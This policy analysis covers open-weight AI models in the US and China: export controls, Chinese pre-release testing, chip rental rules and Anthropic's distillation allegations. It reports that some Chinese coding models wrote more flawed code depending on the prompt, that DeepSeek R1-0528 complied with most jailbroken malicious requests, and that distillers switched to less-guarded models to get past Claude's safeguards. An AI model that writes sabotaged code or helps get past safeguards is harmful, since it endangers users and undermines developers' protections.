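Supporters of the exemption can also correctly point out that nobody can recall foreign weights, but some restrictions could still be useful. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The government could also pressure American hosting companies, which many users of the largest models need. This would mostly affect honest businesses, since a well-funded attacker could use a foreign host or buy a server. It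 would therefore do more to protect American companies from a badly secured model than to keep criminals from using it.

### The proposed remedies

Politicians and researchers have proposed several ways to deal with Chinese open models, but few of the proposals would add tests before release:

| Proposal | Main effect | Tests of open models before release |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Chinese models | Fewer American companies use or host them | None |
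| Industry-run regulator | Companies help to run safety reviews | Only if its rules cover open models |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | The government promotes American open models and assesses foreign ones | None in its sponsor's summary |
| Manhattan Institute's exchange | Laboratories gain antitrust protection if they publish models on a schedule | Required for laboratories that accept |

#### Restrictions on Chinese models

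Axios reports that the administration has considered several restrictions. One was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A milder option was an official advisory discouraging companies from using the models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List over distillation.

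There is some evidence for caution about Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute describes a CrowdStrike study in which DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. In a Booz Allen test, three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for someone who claimed to work for the US government. These results don't prove deliberate sabotage, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has planted a backdoor in a model. The August framework's tests of hacking skill probably wouldn't detect such problems.

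The hosting rule might work much like a ban, because even a careful host could hardly guarantee that a model had no hidden malicious instructions. The Manhattan Institute says checking for them is difficult, if not impossible. A ban would take useful tools away from defenders such as Hugging Face. Venkatasubramanian told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research.

#### An industry-run regulator

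Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Under the plan, AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. NDTV Profit notes that it resembles a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind.

This could answer Cairncross's objection, because engineers at the companies could update tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But the largest closed laboratories have the most staff to send and could end up writing rules for their open competitors. Such a body would need to give real power to companies that sell open models and to people who don't work for any AI company. Representative Lori Trahan prefers a civilian government agency and co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight into a civilian-led federal framework that the public could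 examine.

#### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

This bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), its sponsor, says it would direct the Commerce Department to identify and help remove barriers to using American open models. The department would also assess foreign adversaries' models for security risks, censorship and possible help with weapons. It would publish its findings and compare those models with American ones on cost, performance and adoption.

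Buyers would get better information from this than from a secret review. But the assessments of foreign models would inform people rather than stop a release, and Evans's summary mentions no safety tests that an American model must pass. The bill counts a model as American if US persons developed it and made it available. Some of the largest American open releases in 2026 build on Chinese models, so the government could promote models that are partly Chinese.

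#### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Leading American laboratories want competition law to let them cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes allowing this if the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases instead of waiting for an occasional one.

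The releases would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the laboratories' best products not to reveal valuable secrets. The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models may qualify, and the number will probably shrink. If Chinese developers publish models that would fail the safety evaluation, an American laboratory will have no model that is both competitive and safe enough to release. The laboratories may also find the exchange unattractive because they fear distillation, and anyone can distil a downloaded model without the developer noticing.

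In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government pay for American open models instead. It would promise developers tens of billions of dollars and pay only those whose models meet set standards for performance and safety. Smaller companies could take part even if they didn't want antitrust protection. The plan is expensive, but it would avoid relying on the largest laboratories and could make safety testing a condition of payment.

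Hedlin expects a stronger American position in open models to make an agreement with China easier, because common safety rules would then bind both countries' developers. Without such an agreement, these proposals might win customers for American models, but they wouldn't make Moonshot or Z.ai test a model before publishing it, which only the Chinese government can require.

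## Chinese regulation and the decision to publish weights

The Chinese government already makes companies test AI models before offering them to the public in China, but the tests mostly concern political and social content. Laboratories have much more freedom over their models' hacking skills and over whether to publish the weights.

### The 2023 rules

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exempt those that only develop the technology or offer it elsewhere. A provider has to label generated images and videos, act against users who break the law with its service, and prevent forbidden output such as calls to overthrow the state. If the service could sway public opinion, the provider also needs a security assessment and has to register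 its algorithm.

In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while officials wrote the rules and worked through the first applications, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and spoke on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*. He said the first approvals were effectively licences and have since become more like registrations. The required tests still take a company many working hours, and it sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

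The 2023 delays were three to six times as long as the 30-day maximum in President Trump's June order. DeepSeek released R1 about 17 months after the rules took effect, so the rules evidently didn't prevent rapid progress. A supporter of light regulation could reply that the progress came after officials loosened the approval process. Even the looser rules required more of Chinese laboratories than US federal law required of American ones.

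Most of the duties are written for companies that run the service themselves. DeepSeek can block an answer in its own app, but not for someone who runs R1 on a server in Brazil. If a Chinese firm builds a public chatbot on downloaded Qwen weights, that firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties. It is unclear whether a laboratory that published weights but offered no service in China would have to register.

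This question has stayed mostly theoretical, because the leading laboratories also run services in China. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, told ChinaTalk that no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public without registering it or warning officials first. The CAC's register lists far fewer models than Chinese companies have put on Hugging Face, but Sheehan attributes the difference to updated versions that don't need a new registration.

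### What the required tests leave out

Sheehan says the required tests don't cover hacking, and Irene Zhang points out in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that on paper they don't cover biology either. Officials have also usually tested models through accounts on the company's service, without receiving the weights. They therefore see how a model behaves with the company's filters, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

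CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek show that content rules give little protection against other kinds of misuse. DeepSeek's models repeated more misleading Communist Party narratives than American models did, yet one of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique.

The CAC has other ways to influence companies. It has called in their policy staff for regular meetings, at one time every week. Sheehan thinks a company would be reckless to publish a dangerous model without warning the agency first. In July 2026, during a campaign to clean up AI applications, regulators made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expects the CAC to add hacking tests to its existing ones. This would be easier than creating a new system, as Washington had to do after Claude Mythos Preview.

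Laboratories may do little beyond what officials require. In July, Lily Ottinger, who has visited several of them for ChinaTalk, had the impression that researchers would make models exactly as safe as the law demanded, because they lacked the computing power to do more. That impression now looks too pessimistic for at least two companies. Moonshot has since filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training, and Tencent has published a safety report on Hy4. Neither step is among the requirements that Sheehan described.

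Chinese policy documents do discuss larger dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025 warns that misuse could lead to "catastrophic risks". Sheehan (2026) quotes this passage in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, but cautions against assuming that familiar words mean what they do in Western safety debates. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI mainly covered forbidden content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

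### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. It was his first time attending in person. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* treats the speech as a bid to make China the champion of open AI, particularly for poorer countries.

In *Full text*, Xi (2026) said the world should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", then that AI must be "secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He also criticised countries that stretch the concept of national security too far, which Sheehan reads as aimed at the United States.

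Xi mentioned open source in only one line, and Sheehan doesn't think it changed policy. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had included a very similar line in 2023. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed, since free models are China's best offer to other countries. Graham Webster points out in Tech Policy Press that the Chinese phrase goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and covers more than publishing weights.

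Near the end, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes this was his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. The phrase can mean an AI system escaping human oversight, but Chinese officials have also used it for industrial machinery going wrong, so his use of it doesn't show that he shares the fears of Western safety researchers.

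Xi introduced this passage with a saying that a wise man adapts to changes. The saying comes from a record of policy debates in about 81 BC, partly over how far the state should control the salt and iron industries. Sheehan suspects that Xi was leaving room to change course. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

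### From private talks to draft export controls

Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the meetings. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two of the sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

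None of this had been decided. The restrictions might apply only to future models, and Potkin couldn't establish whether they would ever take effect. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* also reported that the talks were at an early stage, with no enforcement planned.

The ministry made its proposal public on 16 October. With the Ministry of Science and Technology, it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of export-controlled technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core private technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

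- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models met this test, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised evaluation. The ranking could concern overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or even how much people use the model.

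The second test suits the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese laboratories build, because counting only training operations can make such models look weaker than they are. The third test could cover almost any prominent model, because the draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count.

These tests are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Z.ai had no model above two trillion parameters, yet Anthropic found that its GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 would need a licence only if it made a top-ten list or fell under another entry in the draft. One such entry would ban exports of certain technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and another would require licences for some tools that find security flaws. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, classification depends partly on whether a system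 is specifically or mainly for a sensitive use. A general model that is good at hacking might therefore not be covered.

The Commerce Ministry says its planned AI export controls are meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls would also serve an economic purpose by making it easier to stop deals like Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. China had ordered Meta to undo that purchase.

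The draft also treats online services and weights almost the opposite way from the 2023 rules:

| | 2023 rules | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | CAC | Ministry of Commerce |
| Main concern | What the public in China sees | Which technology leaves China |
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Covered when a company offers it to the public in China | Largely exempt |
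| Downloadable weights | Unclear | Covered if the model meets a test |

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the controls would exempt online access. A Chinese company could therefore offer foreigners its best model through an app more easily than as a download. Technology that is already public would also be exempt.

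The government plans streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for new open releases. If companies get these licences easily, little will change for users. But a laboratory would still have to apply, and officials could later stop approving applications automatically. In July, Sheehan had suggested that the Commerce Ministry might be building such a veto, as it did in 2020 when it added algorithms to the list during the dispute over TikTok.

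#### What is already binding

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before exporting any technology in the draft. This applies when they sell or license the technology abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Registration is not a licence. In ChinaTalk's view, the ministry wants better information before it decides what to restrict.

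It is uncertain whether publishing weights for anyone to download counts as licensing them abroad. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases.

On 4 November, 19 days after registration became compulsory, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and so would need a licence under the draft. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release, but the requirement didn't prevent it. The draft gave companies a reason to publish large models before the rules became final, but Moonshot showed no sign of rushing. It published the weights 12 days after launching K3.1 Pro, compared with 11 days for K3 in July.

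The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the controls as a draft and warned companies not to treat the planned automatic licences as exemptions already in force.

### Alibaba's promise and its next model

Alibaba had always kept its strongest line, Qwen Max, closed. In August 2026, it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such promise for a Max model. Epoch AI's list of large Chinese models includes a Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which follows Alibaba's naming style for downloadable models. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Alibaba published the weights.

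In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max Preview with no announced plan to publish its weights. It also gave no parameter count, benchmark scores or date for the full version, according to OhmyNews. Customers had to take out a monthly subscription rather than pay by the token. The subscription costs 39 to 312 yuan (about $6 to $46) and also covers Alibaba's coding and office tools. Unused credits expire at the end of the month.

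Alibaba's closed preview is weak evidence of a permanent change, because the company could still publish the final version's weights. However, Tencent had published the weights of Hy4's preview, so a preview doesn't have to be closed.

Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed. If a rival could host the same model, customers would have less need to subscribe to Alibaba's bundle. The October draft may have added another reason, because its proposed controls may apply to published weights but would largely not affect a subscription service. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the draft's limit. But no public statement connects the decision to the draft, and Alibaba kept its earlier Max models closed long before the draft existed.

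### National policy or a strategy for followers

Openness is probably not a settled national policy, since Alibaba moved back and forth between open and closed releases within three months. Xu calls the idea of a top-down open-source strategy a common misconception and says that a growing number of Chinese developers keep models closed for commercial reasons. Rising training costs will probably lead more of them to do so.

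Other laboratories have recommitted to openness. Shortly after the Reuters report, MiniMax's chief executive pledged 1% of the company's market value to open source, and Z.ai's founder made a similar commitment in a leaked memo. Both may have been trying to discourage the government from imposing limits. Ottinger also met researchers who believed in openness for its own sake because they had learned so much from free software.

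If Chinese companies publish their models only while they are behind, they should stop as they catch up. Alibaba's November decision fits this theory, as does Z.ai's initial restriction of GLM-5.3 to security partners. Moonshot fits less well, because it published K3.1 Pro after the model had outscored OpenAI's flagship on a major index. But American companies still had the best models overall, so nobody knows what Moonshot would do with a clear lead.

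Computing power may explain the difference better, since Moonshot needs outside hosts to help meet demand, while Alibaba has its own cloud and more to gain from keeping customers on it.

The government's tolerance could also be temporary. Sheehan says officials tend to impose heavy burdens on technology companies when they feel confident, but gave AI developers more freedom after ChatGPT made China look far behind. DeepSeek's success has restored some of that confidence. If he is right, the laboratories' progress makes stricter regulation more likely.

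Webster argues that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable. His argument assumes they knew what the models could do, although the required tests didn't measure hacking. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to lead to one. Potkin's sources said officials were already deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against China.

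### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's 18 July article *China's Mythos Moment*, which shares its title with the podcast, imagines three ways the government might respond to a fictional Z.ai model, GLM 6, that is as good at hacking as Mythos.

In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Companies adopt it because it is cheap and excellent, and security researchers discover that it can find unknown flaws as well as Mythos. Chinese companies suffer attacks too, but nobody can recall the weights. The government accepts the damage and adds hacking tests for later models.

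The second scenario is a Chinese version of Project Glasswing. Ministries and state companies such as the electricity grid operator get GLM 6 first and use it to repair their systems, while the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials keep postponing a wider release because none of them wants to be blamed if something goes wrong. Z.ai eventually publishes a weakened version and sells access to the stronger one.

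In the third scenario, the government takes the best model for its own use, partly nationalises the laboratory and gives the public only a weakened version. Zhang, who wrote it, argues that China could risk this because several other laboratories would continue to compete. Three of her colleagues each gave the scenario a 15% chance. The government would have to reverse the message of Xi's speech and give up some of the influence that China gains from open models.

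The second and third scenarios depend on someone recognising the danger before release. Aqib Zakaria, another of the article's writers, doubts anyone would, because regulators don't test for hacking and would have to rely on what the laboratory told them. Zhang replies that officials probably learn a lot from informal contact with companies. Sheehan and Xu expect a delay while banks and public infrastructure get patches, followed by a wider release. Xu adds that a government agency would choose who got early access, whereas Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself.

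An early indication came in August, when Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 first. This resembles the second scenario, but if Z.ai made that decision on its own, it doesn't show that the government can reliably stop a less cautious laboratory.

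## Chips, distillation and the Chinese delays of November 2026

Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, the successor to the model it had at first shared only with selected security partners. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost the chips it rented overseas. The people who told Reuters about these problems blamed a shortage of advanced chips and of outputs from American models, and nobody in the story blamed a rule about releasing weights.

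### What the reports said

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which The Business Times carries in full. One of them partly blamed American safeguards against distillation, which had become increasingly effective. Z.ai still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but new US limits on rented chips could push the launch into early 2027 or later.

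Those limits took effect only on 19 November, so they can hardly explain why a model due that month wasn't ready. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Reuters but attributes Z.ai's delay to reduced access to chips. Reuters reported that distillation safeguards had already slowed the model and that the chip rule threatened to slow it further.

Reuters' sources didn't mention every possible cause. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.2, and a company's first attempt at a much larger model can easily run late. The model is also large enough that it would need an export licence under the Chinese government's October draft. There is no evidence that the draft delayed GLM-5.5, but it is the only way release policy might have done so.

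On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, users will lose less from the delay of GLM-5.5 than it might seem.

Moonshot's warning was conditional. The company had released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, and one person said this six-month interval could stretch to twelve months or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot can still improve its existing model in the meantime, as it did with K3.1 Pro in October.

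The Information reported on 19 November that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million contract for chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware also cites reports by The Information that DeepSeek had trouble with distillation safeguards and by Bloomberg that Asia had excess computing capacity. Most of what is known about the laboratories' plans comes from unnamed sources. The cause of GLM-5.5's absence is hard to check, though the absence itself is easy to confirm.

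### Jie Tang's prediction

In June, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had told Elon Musk on X that he expected China to catch up by the end of the year. Reports of the prediction differ. *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) describes a rival to Fable 5, while ChinaTalk describes a model on par with Mythos.

Whether Tang was right by early December depended on which American model he had to match. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. Z.ai compared it with the newer Mythos 5 and, according to HotNews.ro's *Creștere de 400% a veniturilor unei companii de AI din China*, claimed similar results at finding flaws in source code but admitted that GLM-5.3 was behind on harder exploitation tasks.

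On general work, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than Fable 5, on Artificial Analysis's index in October. Tang was therefore nearly right about the models that existed when he spoke. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models that no Chinese model had matched by early December. GLM-5.5 was Z.ai's best chance of matching them this year.

### Renting chips abroad

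US export controls have required a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 to China since 2022. In late 2023, new rules also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H800, which DeepSeek had used for R1. At the end of 2025, President Trump moved to loosen the controls by allowing sales of the H200, which is about 18 months behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

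These controls covered the shipment of chips but not their use over the internet. A data centre in Malaysia could buy chips that a Chinese laboratory couldn't import, then rent them to that laboratory. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. American companies used some of it, but he thought much of it served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese firms.

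Moonshot depends on this arrangement more than most because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas suppliers. In July 2026, the White House said Moonshot had used Blackwell chips remotely through a site in Thailand. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* relays a CNBC report that the company later discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. Two of CNBC's sources said the company wanted chips to serve users, and one knew of interest in training.

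Moonshot agreed to pay about half the price of the Indonesian deal in advance, compared with a typical 15%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). On a $150 million deal, that would be about $75 million instead of $22.5 million. A company with a good alternative at home would be unlikely to accept such terms.

### The November rule

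On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts remote use of advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Their owner needs permission to start renting that much power to a Chinese company.

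The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate. Reuters equates this with about 750 H100s. Moonshot's proposed European clusters had more than ten times as many chips, and these were Blackwells, which are faster than H100s.

DeepSeek V3 gives an idea of what a laboratory could do just below the limit. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. With 750 of them, the same training would take

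2,788,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,717 hours

or about five months. A laboratory could live with that. But the largest released Chinese model used roughly six times as much computation, which would take over two and a half years at the same rate. The limit therefore leaves room for experiments and smaller models but rules out training a new flagship on one such cluster. Splitting the work between data centres doesn't avoid it, because the rule counts linked sites together.

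Under the rule, officials will consider licence applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Moonshot may therefore have lost little of its existing capacity so far, although it has already given up some that it expected to use next year.

Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, with exceptions for some American companies. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries. Lenders have become cautious too. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* reports that banks now need clearance from Washington to proceed with a loan for an Indonesian company whose customers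 are all American.

Some data-centre companies are dropping customers, though only partly because of the rule. DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, is ending contracts for 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia with a unit of Megaspeed, which rents chips to Chinese customers. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne acted after the US put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist over allegations that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Ending such contracts is consistent with Bloomberg's report of excess capacity in the region, because Chinese laboratories can be short of computing power while chips they are no longer allowed to rent sit idle.

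The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its limits on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce those limits. Washington has decided to control the chips rather than the weights, which is roughly what opponents of the fourth claim recommend. But the new rule is not light regulation, so if it slows Chinese laboratories, that will be evidence against the idea that light regulation decides the race.

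### Moving to Chinese chips

The alternative to rented Nvidia chips is Chinese ones. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Z.ai says it tested a cheaper version of GLM-5.3 entirely on chips made in China. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, but the person who described its operations to Reuters said domestic capacity couldn't make up for the loss of overseas computing.

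Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 2,000 | 35,000 to 50,000 | 17 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Data read from memory each second | 4 TB | 19.2 to 22 TB | about 5 times |

These are chip specifications and don't measure how well the chips train a model. The gap is smaller for some work, because a chip generating answers often spends more time reading the model from memory than calculating. Huawei can also connect many more chips, and China has plenty of electricity to run them.

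China still has to manufacture the chips. At a conference in January, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said China's main bottlenecks were production capacity and software, and that the worst problem was lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has a translation. Qian agrees that electricity cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory, and adds that the shortage leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. A laboratory with few chips therefore has fewer chances to discover methods that need fewer chips.

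Money is also scarce. Z.ai's revenue grew 400% to $142 million in the first half of 2026, but it spent more than twice that on research and development. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, over 200 times Z.ai's. Even without export controls, Z.ai couldn't have bought computing power on Anthropic's scale with its own revenue.

### What distillation transfers

To distil a model, a laboratory sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student reads each saved answer one token at a time and predicts what comes next. Training reduces the loss

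loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gave to that token. If the student gave the right token a 10% chance, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 80%, it adds only 0.22. Over millions of answers, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

The most valuable material for distillation is the reasoning that a teacher model writes before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach that answer. American laboratories therefore hide or summarise this reasoning. A teacher model can also mark the student's answers, write practice problems or clean up training data.

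Distillation can save a laboratory a lot of research into how to make a model reason, program and use tools. But the laboratory still needs a great deal of computing power to train a strong base model, and more chips to train it on the other model's answers and serve users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore argues that distillation makes export controls more important. It also argues that people who see rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed overlook what the laboratories took from American models.

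It is less clear whether distillation transfers dangerous skills. The Decoder suggests K3 was weak at hacking because Claude's filters blocked the answers it needed. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that distilling general reasoning can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even if the saved answers contain little about those subjects. Both could be true if general reasoning gives the student part of the skill and specialised examples supply the rest.

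Distillation can transfer a model's skills without its safeguards. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment by CTGT, a small San Francisco company, which trained a model on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but CTGT's model acknowledged the evidence. The experiment covered only political censorship and one trained model, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's warning that a model distilled from Claude won't inherit Claude's refusals.

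### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted another 28.8 million, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, it had linked seven Chinese companies to distillation and published much larger figures:

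| Company | February report | September report | Period in the September report | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
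| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | – |

The daily averages are needed because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek's total is well below Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek's 14 days may have been unusually busy, so the rate can't be extended to the whole summer. The five September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but Alibaba's total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two shouldn't be added.

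An exchange also isn't the same as a training example, since Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi.

The allegation about GLM-5.3 matters most to the dispute over safety. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they were less well protected. If that is right, safeguards meant to stop criminals also slowed a competitor. Withholding a model may work even better, since Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. This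 supports the Chinese publication Founder Park's view that restricted release helps the leading laboratory stay ahead. Release policy therefore partly determines what competitors can train on, because they can try to distil any strong model on public sale.

### Denials and doubts

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. In July, it told China's *National Business Daily* that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. Z.ai didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later claims. Anthropic competes with all these companies and campaigns for export controls. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures.

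Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk looked for evidence in the models themselves. They gave several open-weight models 90 questions, together with the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that K3 continued some of these openings in ways strikingly similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The American model Inkling and a DeepSeek model did not show this similarity to Claude.

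This makes distillation more plausible in K3's case, because it shows that reasoning models don't all sound alike. But the researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could have picked up the style from Claude's answers on public web pages, for example. The DeepSeek result also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's allegations, although DeepSeek may have collected the material for a later model.

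Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to improve K3. But because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two and a half weeks in total when K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used it for some late training but not to build the base model. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot's requests had gone overwhelmingly to the older Opus models.

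OpenAI linked a campaign that began on 1 July to people associated with Moonshot. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports a peak of 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. By then K3 had been on sale for more than a week, so most of this activity could only have helped a later model.

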